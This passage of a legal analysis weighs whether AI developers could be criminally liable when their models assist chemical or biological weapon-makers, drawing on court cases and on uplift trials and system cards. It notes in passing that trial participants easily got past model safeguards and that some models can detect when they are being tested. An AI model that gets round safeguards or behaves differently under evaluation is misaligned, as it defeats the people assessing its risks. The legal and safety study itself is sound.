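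Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company in Buffalo, sold morphine to Dr. John Tate, who practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 doses a day, and he was selling them to addicts and dealers.

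Besides filling Tate's orders, the company sold narcotics in bulk at a 50 per cent discount and once sent him a red sticker suggesting that he buy ahead. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source, and about 27 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted were its customers. It dropped its 5,000-tablet listings when the bureau asked, but kept selling to Tate in lots of 1,000. The Court held that a jury could infer from these facts that the company had joined Tate's scheme, even though its staff had never met him.

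The Court distinguished *Falcone* partly by the kind of goods sold. Anybody may buy sugar, so a large order proves little. The law restricted morphine because of the harm it could do, so a seller who received a huge order from a small-town doctor could tell what was going on. Justice Rutledge contrasted toy pistols and hunting rifles with machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters.

A general-purpose model resembles sugar, because its buyers are mostly students, programmers and office workers, and the developer learns nothing from a subscription about what a customer wants. Particular requests can be more like Tate's orders. A model would also be more like morphine if a company built a version without weapons safeguards for approved laboratories and then sold it to people it had not approved. The restriction would be evidence that the company understood the danger, and the unusual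 sale would be evidence that it knew something about the buyer.

A developer would stress two limits of *Direct Sales*. The charge was conspiracy, which requires an agreement. The Court also said in a footnote that a seller who did nothing to stimulate sales might not be guilty, even after a long series of sales to a buyer it knew was breaking the law.

Some courts have thought that whether a seller's knowledge is enough for liability should depend on how serious the buyer's crime is. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), a federal appeals court said that someone who sells a gun knowing that the buyer wants it for a murder could hardly escape liability by showing that he charged full price. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California court threw out a conspiracy charge against the owner of a telephone answering service who knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. But it suggested that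 knowledge alone might be enough if he kept taking messages for customers he knew were extorting ransom or distributing heroin. Hosted access to a model is a similar continuing service, and a chemical weapons plot is graver than extortion or heroin distribution. *Lauria* is a state decision and does not bind federal courts, though a federal prosecutor would probably cite it.

### What an accomplice knows in advance

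In *Rosemond*, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the gap between knowledge and intent, at least for people who take part in the crime. Justus Rosemond went with two others to sell a pound of marijuana in a park. A buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and one of the three fired at him. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun in a drug crime, or with aiding whoever had used it. The Court held that he could be guilty of aiding without having touched the gun, as long as he chose to take part in the deal knowing that one of the others would be armed. He did not have to want the gun there, and could have joined "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

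But he had to know in advance, which the Court defined as knowing while he could still do something about it, such as walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court sent the case back.

The timing rule applies fairly naturally to the two ways of releasing a model. A developer that offers hosted access can close a weapon-maker's account once it learns about him, so continuing to serve him is a choice. A developer that published its weights a year earlier cannot take them back, so it is more like an accomplice who learns about a gun only when it is fired.

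In a footnote reproduced by FindLaw, the Court's majority described a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and expressed no view on what it would take to convict him. Justice Alito, who dissented in part, noted that some of the Court's older cases seemed to require purpose while others seemed to accept knowledge. The 2014 decision therefore left open whether a supplier who knew but did not care could be convicted.

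### Platforms, guns and internet connections

The Court has since said more about such suppliers, mostly in civil cases. The first was *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, had not done enough to remove it, and had promoted its posts through their recommendation software. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and had at most stood back and watched. Citing *Direct Sales*, they left room for a different result where a company served a terrorist group in an unusual way or sold it something dangerous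 enough.

Justice Kagan built on that decision in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), which was also unanimous. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers, claiming that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, but not if they knowingly broke a gun law, so Mexico had to show that they had aided and abetted the illegal sales under section 2. The Court accepted that some dealers were breaking the law and that the manufacturers knew it, but held that this was not enough. A claim of aiding and abetting normally concerns specific crimes, and someone who accuses a company of aiding a whole category of crime has to show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Justice Kagan also cited the *Rosemond* footnote for the rule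 that routine activity which incidentally helps a crime is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting. That rule is less favourable to prosecutors than the footnote itself, which had left the question open.

Mexico's lead allegation was that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them. The Court found this implausible because the manufacturers sold to independent distributors and Mexico had not named the dealers. Justice Kagan also doubted whether selling to a known lawbreaker, on the same terms as everyone else, could ever be aiding and abetting "without more". A developer that hosts its own model would rely on this passage if its staff had identified a user who was making a weapon and left his account open. The prosecutor would answer that guns pass from the maker to a distributor to a dealer, whereas a hosted model writes its answers directly for the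 person committing the crime and tailors them to his project.

Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not policed their dealers or made serial numbers harder to remove, and that they had designed guns that appealed to cartels. The Court treated the first two complaints as mere failures to act, which rarely amount to aiding and abetting unless the defendant has an independent duty to act. On the third, it noted that ordinary buyers liked the same guns. A developer could likewise argue that not building safeguards was a mere failure to act, and that ordinary users also value a model's skill in chemistry. If a legislature required developers to block their models from helping with weapons, that would create the missing duty, and failing to build the safeguards would then be stronger evidence against them.

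The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) went further still. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, 163,148 notices identifying connections used to pirate music. In that period Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, threw out the finding of liability. A service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, which can be shown only by proving that it encouraged infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement and had no substantial lawful use. Cox was therefore not liable for continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

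Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. Under it, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who announced that another company had cut him off for piracy. She would have applied the common law, which sometimes infers intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for intentionally aiding the shooting even if he would rather it did not happen. Her approach still requires fairly specific knowledge, and she thought the record companies could not prove the necessary intent.

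### Why the civil cases carry over only in part

*Smith & Wesson* has the most weight for a criminal case because the Court was interpreting section 2, the criminal statute, even though the suit was civil. The Court's account of aiding and abetting applies directly to a developer charged as an accomplice. But it does not settle what "knowingly assist" means in section 229, which does not contain the words "aid and abet".

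The civil statute in *Taamneh* refers to "knowingly providing substantial assistance", which is closer to the wording of the assistance clauses. A developer would point out that the Court read even that phrase in light of the common law and required a conscious, culpable part in the wrongdoing. But that statute uses the phrase to define aiding and abetting, and Congress wrote section 229 to carry out a treaty that forbids assisting anyone "in any way". A court might therefore think that Congress wanted section 229 to be broader.

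Of these cases, *Cox* applies least well to section 229. The Copyright Act has no provision on helping others to infringe, and Justice Thomas was unwilling to extend liability that judges had largely created, since Congress usually provides for such liability expressly when it wants it. Congress did so in section 229(a)(2). It is hard to imagine a court accepting the result of the two-part *Cox* test here, because a developer that hosts its model could knowingly coach a poisoner and escape liability on the grounds that the model has plenty of lawful uses and the developer never encouraged poisoning.

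A prosecutor also has to meet a higher standard of proof, proving every element beyond reasonable doubt. A civil plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and at the start of a case, as in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, only that it is plausible. A developer whose conduct would not be aiding and abetting even in a civil suit should therefore not be liable under section 2. The civil rulings would protect it less under the assistance clauses if a court decided that those clauses require only knowledge.

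### Wilful blindness

The doctrine of wilful blindness is meant to stop companies from avoiding liability by choosing not to find out. The leading statement is in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and supplied the copies to American sellers. It asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any US patents but did not tell him that it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and reported that he had found no infringement.

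The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha was liable for inducing infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, and that wilful blindness counted as knowledge. Under that doctrine, which the Court borrowed from criminal law, a defendant must both believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Being aware of a serious risk and doing nothing about it is recklessness, which does not count as knowledge. Pentalpha met both requirements, mainly because it had withheld information from the lawyer.

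For an AI company, wilful blindness depends on which fact the company avoided. If managers expect a test to show that their model gives real help with toxins, and cancel it so that nobody has the result in writing, a jury could find them wilfully blind to the model's abilities. They would still not know, or have avoided learning, that any particular user was making a toxin. If instead a moderator tells her manager that one customer seems to be making a nerve agent, and the manager orders her to delete the conversation and not to look at the account again, the manager's conduct is very close to Pentalpha's.

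A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what users do with it, so a prosecutor might call the release a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. This argument would probably fail, because such a developer seldom believes that a particular downloader is making weapons, and companies have other reasons to publish weights. It would probably also fail for privacy settings that prevent a company from keeping business customers' conversations, unless someone chose those settings with a suspect in mind. When Mexico accused gun makers of a "see-no-evil" approach to their dealers, the U.S. Supreme Court found only indifference.

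Wilful blindness can satisfy a knowledge requirement, but it does not by itself prove that a defendant wanted a crime to succeed. It is therefore more useful to a prosecutor under the assistance clauses than under section 2.

### Whose knowledge counts

A court would normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, such as when a moderator reads a weapon-maker's conversation. Just Security traces the rule to *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court held a railroad criminally responsible for what an employee did within the scope of his job and partly for the railroad's benefit.

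The law is less clear when an automated filter flags a conversation that no employee opens. The filter is not an employee, so under ordinary principles the company does not yet know what the conversation contains, although a habit of ignoring flags could be evidence of wilful blindness. The guide suggests that courts may one day ask whether an AI agent acted within the scope of its "employment", which would make the company easier to convict.

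Knowledge may also be split among employees. For example, a tester may know that the model can help with a toxin, while a moderator knows that a certain user wants one. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, because it could hold a company liable when no one in it had a guilty mind. A prosecutor with emails showing that one person had both pieces of information would not need to combine employees' knowledge.

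### Backpage and FedEx

The Backpage and FedEx prosecutions show what evidence of intent looks like in practice. In 2018 the Justice Department charged seven people who had created or run Backpage, partly under the Travel Act. That statute requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, in this case prostitution. Just Security compares this to the intent required for aiding and abetting. Besides editing advertisements and coaching advertisers, Backpage's managers allegedly capped the number of reports they sent to the national centre for missing children and pursued the market that Craigslist left when it closed its adult section. Two officers pleaded guilty and testified. In 2023 a jury convicted three more people, though it convicted one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, on only one count, for money laundering.

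In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that supplied them without proper prescriptions, allegedly continuing even after arrests and convictions at some of the pharmacies. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million, but FedEx went to trial. The judge, Charles Breyer, was reportedly sceptical that prosecutors could prove intent, and asked to hear from two drug agents who had dealt regularly with FedEx and never told it to stop serving online pharmacies. Soon afterwards the government dropped the case without giving a reason. No court ruled on whether FedEx's conduct was criminal, so the dismissal is weaker authority than a judgment.

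The guide draws three factors from the contrast: how detailed and targeted the help was, whether it mainly served criminals or served them in the same way as everyone else, and whether the company had shaped its product and business around the crime. The guide concludes that a general-purpose system with mostly lawful users is unlikely to make its maker secondarily liable. The risk would rise if the company configured the system to make illegal output easier to get, taught users to evade its safeguards, or tried to attract customers who wanted to break the law.

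The first factor is hard to apply to AI, since a hosted model tailors its help without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The other two concern choices that people at the company would have to make, so they are better evidence of what those people intended. The factors come from cases about purpose, and according to the guide, lawyers should separately analyse statutes that depend on knowledge. If "knowingly" in the assistance clauses means only knowledge, a company could meet that requirement even if all three factors suggest it had no unlawful purpose.

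### Recklessness

Neither assistance clause punishes recklessness, but some state homicide laws do. If people died, a state prosecutor who could not prove knowledge might charge the developer under one of those laws. The precedents Just Security collects are not encouraging for the prosecutor. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. The state argued that Ford's executives knew of the defect and chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

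The guide's example of a successful case is *People v. Knoller* (2007), which did not involve technology. Marjorie Knoller kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building and ignored repeated advice to muzzle and train them. Before the dogs killed a neighbour, she had seen about 30 incidents in which they threatened or attacked people and animals. The California Supreme Court held that she could be convicted of murder only if she had been aware that she was endangering somebody's life. The guide suggests that the equivalent for a developer would be receiving repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, and then deciding not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards.

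Some states also have facilitation offences that require a mental state between knowledge and recklessness. New York punishes a person who gives aid "believing it probable" that the recipient intends a crime, if the aid helps the recipient commit a felony. This could cover a developer that thought a particular user was probably making a weapon. A developer that knew only that such users must exist would have a good argument that the offence does not apply, because it refers to aiding "a person who intends" the crime.

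## What do developers know about the weapons help their models can give?

The narrower reading of "knowingly" is probably the right one, and it requires a prosecutor to prove that the developer knew what a particular user was doing and knew that its model was helping him. Developers publish evidence about the help their models can give. The largest ones release a system card with each new model, a long document that describes how they tested it and what safeguards they added. Evidence about users is in account records and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see.

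### What developers have published

In June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected coming models to reach the high-risk class in the company's safety framework (Fortune, 2025). They worried about "novice uplift", meaning that a model might let people with little scientific training do things that used to require expertise. The next month OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in that class as a precaution and added safeguards. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May because, according to the model's *System card*, it could not rule out the level of weapons help for which its policy requires them. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies did the same in 2025.

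Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

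A prosecutor could use such statements in court. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. A company usually cannot offer its own statements in its defence, but if the government reads out one passage, the company can ask for the jury to hear any other passage that fairness requires. For example, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its September card that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but further on it wrote that this is "difficult to say with full confidence" and that it had treated earlier models as having them "conservatively". The phrase "could not rule out" is weaker still, because a developer may be unable to rule out something it thinks unlikely, whereas wilful blindness requires a belief that the fact is highly probable.

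The defence would also ask which version of the model the company had tested. Anthropic ran its expert exercises on an earlier version with the safeguards removed, to find out what the model could do. The public version, Fable, has filters that block dangerous requests. A developer that offers hosted access could therefore say it knew the model could help a weapon-maker but believed the safeguards would prevent this. A developer that publishes weights would struggle to make that argument, because users can remove the safeguards, and tests without them come close to measuring the help a determined user will get.

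The prosecutor would then look for signs that the company knew its safeguards were failing. Anthropic describes the remaining catastrophic risk as low but "not negligible". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology. That looks like reasonable tuning, unless internal messages show that someone warned the company that weapon-makers were getting past the safeguards.

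The expert ratings in these cards are mixed. In the September tests, two chemistry experts compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar findings from Anthropic's November card. Most participants in two planning exercises said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would cross the threshold. That omission weakens Anthropic's claim that its model fell below the threshold, since Anthropic also set the threshold.

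### What the trials found

Most uplift trials give one group of people an AI model and the internet, and another group only the internet. The early trials found little difference between the groups. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant uplift in any published study that made this comparison. The largest was an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, and the research organisation RAND ran another with 45. The review added that finding information is only an early step towards an attack, and that later steps need materials, equipment and practical skill. These findings would help a developer charged over a model from 2024, but would help much less with a newer model.

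Later trials of planning and problem-solving found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in which participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the weaker Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the eight problem sets had expert scores, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. A prosecutor could use that finding against a company that said it had relied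 on its safeguards.

Studies of laboratory work, by contrast, have not shown a clear effect from using models. In the largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals by filters do not explain the result. People with models tended to get further before they stopped. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. Two smaller laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants, did not show a clear effect either.

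METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, contrasts this result with a benchmark on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments exaggerate this barrier. They questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that all three could accurately guide a motivated user through producing a dangerous virus. But accurate guidance is only part of the task, and the novices in the laboratory trial often failed even with models to consult. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that uplift so far is mainly in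 digital tasks, and warn against comparing figures from such different kinds of studies.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence for the defence, because a developer that had read it could honestly doubt that its model would enable a novice to make a working weapon. But the assistance clauses do not require a working weapon, so a model that only improved the planning could still have assisted. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so a company that sells a much stronger model in late 2026 and has more worrying results of its own could not rely on it for long.

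Some developers compare their model with a rival's. Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a small trial to see whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial involved no laboratory work. Such a comparison measures marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. It could help a developer show that the release was not reckless, but it is weak evidence of what the developer knew. If both models helped novices a great deal, the difference between them could be close to zero, and the law does not excuse help just because it was available elsewhere.

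### Notice of a particular user

Capability tests do not show a developer which users are making weapons. With hosted access, the first sign usually comes from an automated filter, which blocks a request or flags an account for human review. For some models, the conversation also remains available for a while. Users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Until someone reads the conversation, a prosecutor would have to rely on wilful blindness.

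A flag is stronger evidence of bad intent when the filter flags fewer harmless questions. If the filter flags thousands of biology students for every person with bad intentions, a single flag is almost no evidence against an account. A developer that makes its filter more accurate will therefore find it harder to justify ignoring a flag, and it needs enough staff to review them.

When a moderator reads a conversation about weapons, the review log records when she opened it, what she decided and whether the account stayed open. If she understood the conversation and the account stayed open, the log is probably the strongest evidence a prosecutor could find against a company that did not want anyone hurt.

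Warnings from outside can have the same effect if they are specific. A police message naming an account would be hard to explain away. A report that terrorists are experimenting with chatbots would show only that such users exist, which the developer probably knew already. The narcotics bureau's warning in *Direct Sales* was between these in specificity. It did not name Dr. Tate, but his orders were large enough to single him out.

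Warnings from staff need the same care. A jury may find a safety researcher's memo arguing that a model is too dangerous to release damning, and the memo would matter a good deal in a state prosecution for recklessness. Under the assistance clauses, a two-line email from a moderator describing what one customer is trying to make would be stronger evidence than the memo.

Developers may know most about the customers they vet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable. Applicants have to explain who they are and what they want the model for, and the company could compare those answers with their later requests. Vetting should keep most weapon-makers out. If one were approved, though, the company could find it harder to argue that he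 was an anonymous subscriber.

A developer that publishes its model's weights could still learn about a weapon-maker who asked it for technical support, and answering the request would be a new act of assistance.

### When a company "knows" something

A company can know things only through people. In *New York Central* (1909), the leading case on when a company is criminally liable for its employees' acts, the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that an assistant traffic manager had given to sugar shippers. It did so despite the railroad's argument that punishing it would really punish innocent shareholders. A company can be liable even if its policy forbade the act. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), an antitrust case, a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction for a purchasing agent's threat to a supplier, although his managers had told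 him not to make it. An AI company whose rules require moderators to close weapon-makers' accounts could likewise be liable if a moderator left one open to keep a valuable customer. If she left it open because she secretly supported the customer's plan, the company could argue that she was not acting for its benefit.

Each of a developer's employees may know only part of what matters. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount, and the bank did not file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees knew different parts of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability as a result. It also said a jury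 could find that a company acted wilfully if it was flagrantly indifferent to its duties. The Supreme Court has never adopted the theory that a company has its employees' collective knowledge, and a 2010 ruling against it leaves the appeals courts divided.

The bank had a legal duty to report the withdrawals, so it had reason to make sure its staff combined what they each knew. An AI company accused of assisting a poisoner may have had no similar duty. Collective knowledge also matters less when one moderator reads a whole conversation, because she sees both what the user wants and what the model told him. She may not be able to judge whether the answers were any good. If she asks a company biologist and he says they were, both of them know enough. If nobody asks, the prosecutor may have to rely on the disputed theory of collective knowledge or show that the company deliberately kept its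 moderators and scientists apart.

### Does the law reward developers who do not test?

If guilt depends on knowledge, a careful developer seems to be worse off than a careless one. When a developer runs trials and records that its model helps novices, a prosecutor can show those results to a jury. A competitor that released an equally capable model without testing it can truthfully say that it did not know. A lawyer concerned only with the risk of prosecution might advise a developer not to test.

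The argument is strongest if a court decides that general awareness is enough under the assistance clauses, since a capability test then provides most of the proof. It also has force under state recklessness laws, which require that the defendant was aware of a serious risk. It is much weaker under the narrower reading of "knowingly", because capability tests do not identify poisoners, and a competitor that skipped the tests could be just as guilty once a moderator had read a poisoner's conversations.

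Testing can also help the defence. A company that found a danger, added safeguards and checked that they worked has good evidence that it expected its model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that never tested can say only that it did not think about the danger, and a jury may not believe this if the company advertises its model's skill in science.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a company that cancels a test because it expects bad results can be treated as knowing of the danger, but one that never thought the danger likely, or that skipped tests to save money, cannot. Published results should gradually narrow this gap. By late 2026 a developer could hardly deny suspecting that its model was above a weapons threshold if a competitor had publicly placed a model that performs about as well above one. The prosecutor would still need to prove that the developer had deliberately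 avoided finding out, and a small company could plausibly say that it could not afford the trials.

A company might also try to keep test results confidential by having the tests done through its lawyers, but attorney-client privilege would give it limited protection. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still ask the scientists what they had seen the model do.

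Legislation can take away a developer's choice about whether to assess these risks. Anthropic says that its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which deal with how large developers assess serious risks. Where the law requires an assessment, skipping it is no longer a safe way to stay ignorant. But such laws mostly apply to the largest developers, and companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so whatever they record can still become evidence against them. This gives developers a reason to do the required tests badly. A developer might use easy questions, too few participants or a version of the model that refuses to answer, and then report that it found nothing alarming. Bengio and colleagues point out that even tests done in good faith can miss things, because some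 models can detect when they are being tested. Mandatory testing therefore solves the problem only if someone outside the company checks the quality of the tests.

The same incentive may do more harm to the monitoring of users, because a company that reads flagged conversations takes on a risk that one with no filters avoids. Wilful blindness applies more readily to a company that refuses to open its flags than to one that never built a filter, unless the second company left the filter out in order not to know. A careful company can easily protect itself by closing the account as soon as it understands what the user is doing. A developer that learns something alarming from a capability test faces a much harder choice, since it may have to delay the release or spend months on safeguards, so the temptation not to find out is likely to be greatest there.

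## Do other countries' laws reach further?

In the United States, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that a developer knew it was helping a particular weapon-maker. Several other countries accept a less culpable state of mind. In England, a person can be guilty of assisting a crime they believe will happen, even if they do not want it to. Australia's chemical weapons act covers some reckless help, and Germany punishes gross carelessness. These laws come closer to covering a developer that knows its model is dangerous but not who is using it. No court in these countries appears to have applied them to an AI model, so lawyers can only infer from the wording how they would apply.

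### The British weapons acts

Neither of the UK's implementing statutes has an assistance clause. The *Biological Weapons Act 1974* makes it an offence to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a germ or toxin of a type and in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, or equipment designed to use one for hostile purposes. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* covers using, developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons, taking part in their transfer, and making military preparations to use them. Both Acts carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

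The UK Parliament added a transfer offence to the Biological Weapons Act in December 2001. A person may not transfer a germ or toxin, or "make arrangements" for somebody else to transfer one, if it is likely to end up in non-peaceful use and the person "knows or has reason to believe" this. That is a lower standard than "knowingly" in the US statutes, because someone can have reason to believe something without believing it. But the offence concerns physical material, so it does not cover a model that only explains how to make a toxin. An AI agent that orders a toxin for a user comes closer. The prosecutor would not need to prove that the developer knew the user wanted a weapon, only that it had reason to believe it. The developer would reply that the user made the arrangements and its software merely carried them out.

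The chemical act has a similar transfer offence. An accused has a defence if he proves that he had no reason to suspect that the item was a chemical weapon, or if he did suspect it and told the police or the government as soon as he reasonably could. A developer that found a suspicious order in its agent's records would therefore have a strong reason to report it.

The chemical convention requires Britain to prohibit assistance too, and Britain does so mainly through its general criminal law. Anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a crime is guilty of it, much as in the United States, but English judges have been readier to convict a supplier who knows about the crime and does not care. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge operator at a colliery told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit, then gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld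 the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the overloading. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun for a murder may be interested only in his profit and still be an accomplice. In *Rosemond*, the US Supreme Court expressly left open whether such a seller is an accomplice.

Aiding and abetting laws would still not reach most developers. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to assist the crime and know any existing facts that make it criminal, and that foreseeing the crime is only evidence of intent. *Secondary Parties Crime*, an article by the London barristers' chambers 6KBW, explains that there must also be a crime to assist.

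The two weapons acts do not apply to a foreigner who makes a weapon abroad, so someone in Britain who helped would not be an accomplice to a British crime. Section 50 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* therefore makes it a crime to aid, abet, counsel, procure or incite a foreigner to do something abroad that the weapons acts would forbid a UK person to do. The maximum sentence is again life. The government's explanatory note to the 2001 Act describes a UK person outside the country who helps a foreigner, but the section has no such limit, and a court would follow the section. An engineer in London who knowingly helped a foreign poisoner abroad could therefore be guilty. Section 50 uses the verbs of the general law, so a court would probably require the same intent as that law does.

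### Weapons training

Another British offence fits what a chatbot does much better. Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000, printed in *Part VI Miscellaneous* (2000), sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for anyone who "provides instruction or training" in making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Providing instruction includes making it available "either generally or to one or more specific persons". The government's notes, *Sections 54–55* (2000), explain that nobody has to receive the instruction and that the offence could cover someone who puts it on the internet for terrorist purposes.

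A prosecutor could argue that a model that will explain a weapon to any user makes instruction available generally. The developer could answer that the weights are not instructions and that no instruction exists until a user asks for it. That answer is stronger if the model normally refuses such requests.

The argument may never matter, because section 54 gives a defence to anyone whose action was "wholly for a purpose other than assisting, preparing for or participating in terrorism". According to the notes, the defendant only has to point to some evidence of an innocent purpose, and the prosecutor must then disprove that purpose. A company that sells subscriptions to the public could easily point to such evidence. The defence depends on the company's purpose, so it could succeed even if the user was a terrorist.

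Under the *Terrorism Act 2000*, terrorism also requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and an aim of influencing a government or intimidating the public. Somebody who taught a jealous husband to make a poison would therefore also have the section 54 defence, although he could be guilty of helping with a murder. Section 54 poses a serious legal risk to an extremist who fine-tunes a model to teach weapon-making, but only a small one to an ordinary developer.

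### Believing that a crime will happen

Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* goes much further. It creates three offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not in Scotland. Each requires an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" a crime. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the act helped anybody, and under section 49 it does not matter whether the crime takes place. A developer could be guilty even if the would-be weapon-maker read the model's answer and gave up. The maximum sentence is normally the same as for the crime itself, which is life imprisonment for either kind of weapon.

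Section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* applies to a helper who intends to encourage or assist a crime. A court may not infer this intention merely because help was a foreseeable consequence of what he did. A developer that does not want weapon-makers to use its model therefore does not commit this offence.

Section 45 does not require intent, but the helper must believe that the offence will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Believing that it might be committed is not enough, but under section 49(7), believing that it will be committed if certain conditions are met can be. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man, believing that he will use it on his wife if she asks for a divorce, cannot escape liability by arguing that she might not ask for one.

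Section 46 covers a helper who does not know which crime he is assisting. For example, a man who lends his van to a gang is guilty if he believes that they will commit either a robbery or a kidnapping and that the van will help. The prosecutor has to list the possible offences in the indictment, though not every one the gang might have had in mind. In *R v Sadique and Hussain* (2011), which the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association summarises, two men accused of supplying drug dealers with chemicals for bulking out drugs argued that this offence was too vague to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument.

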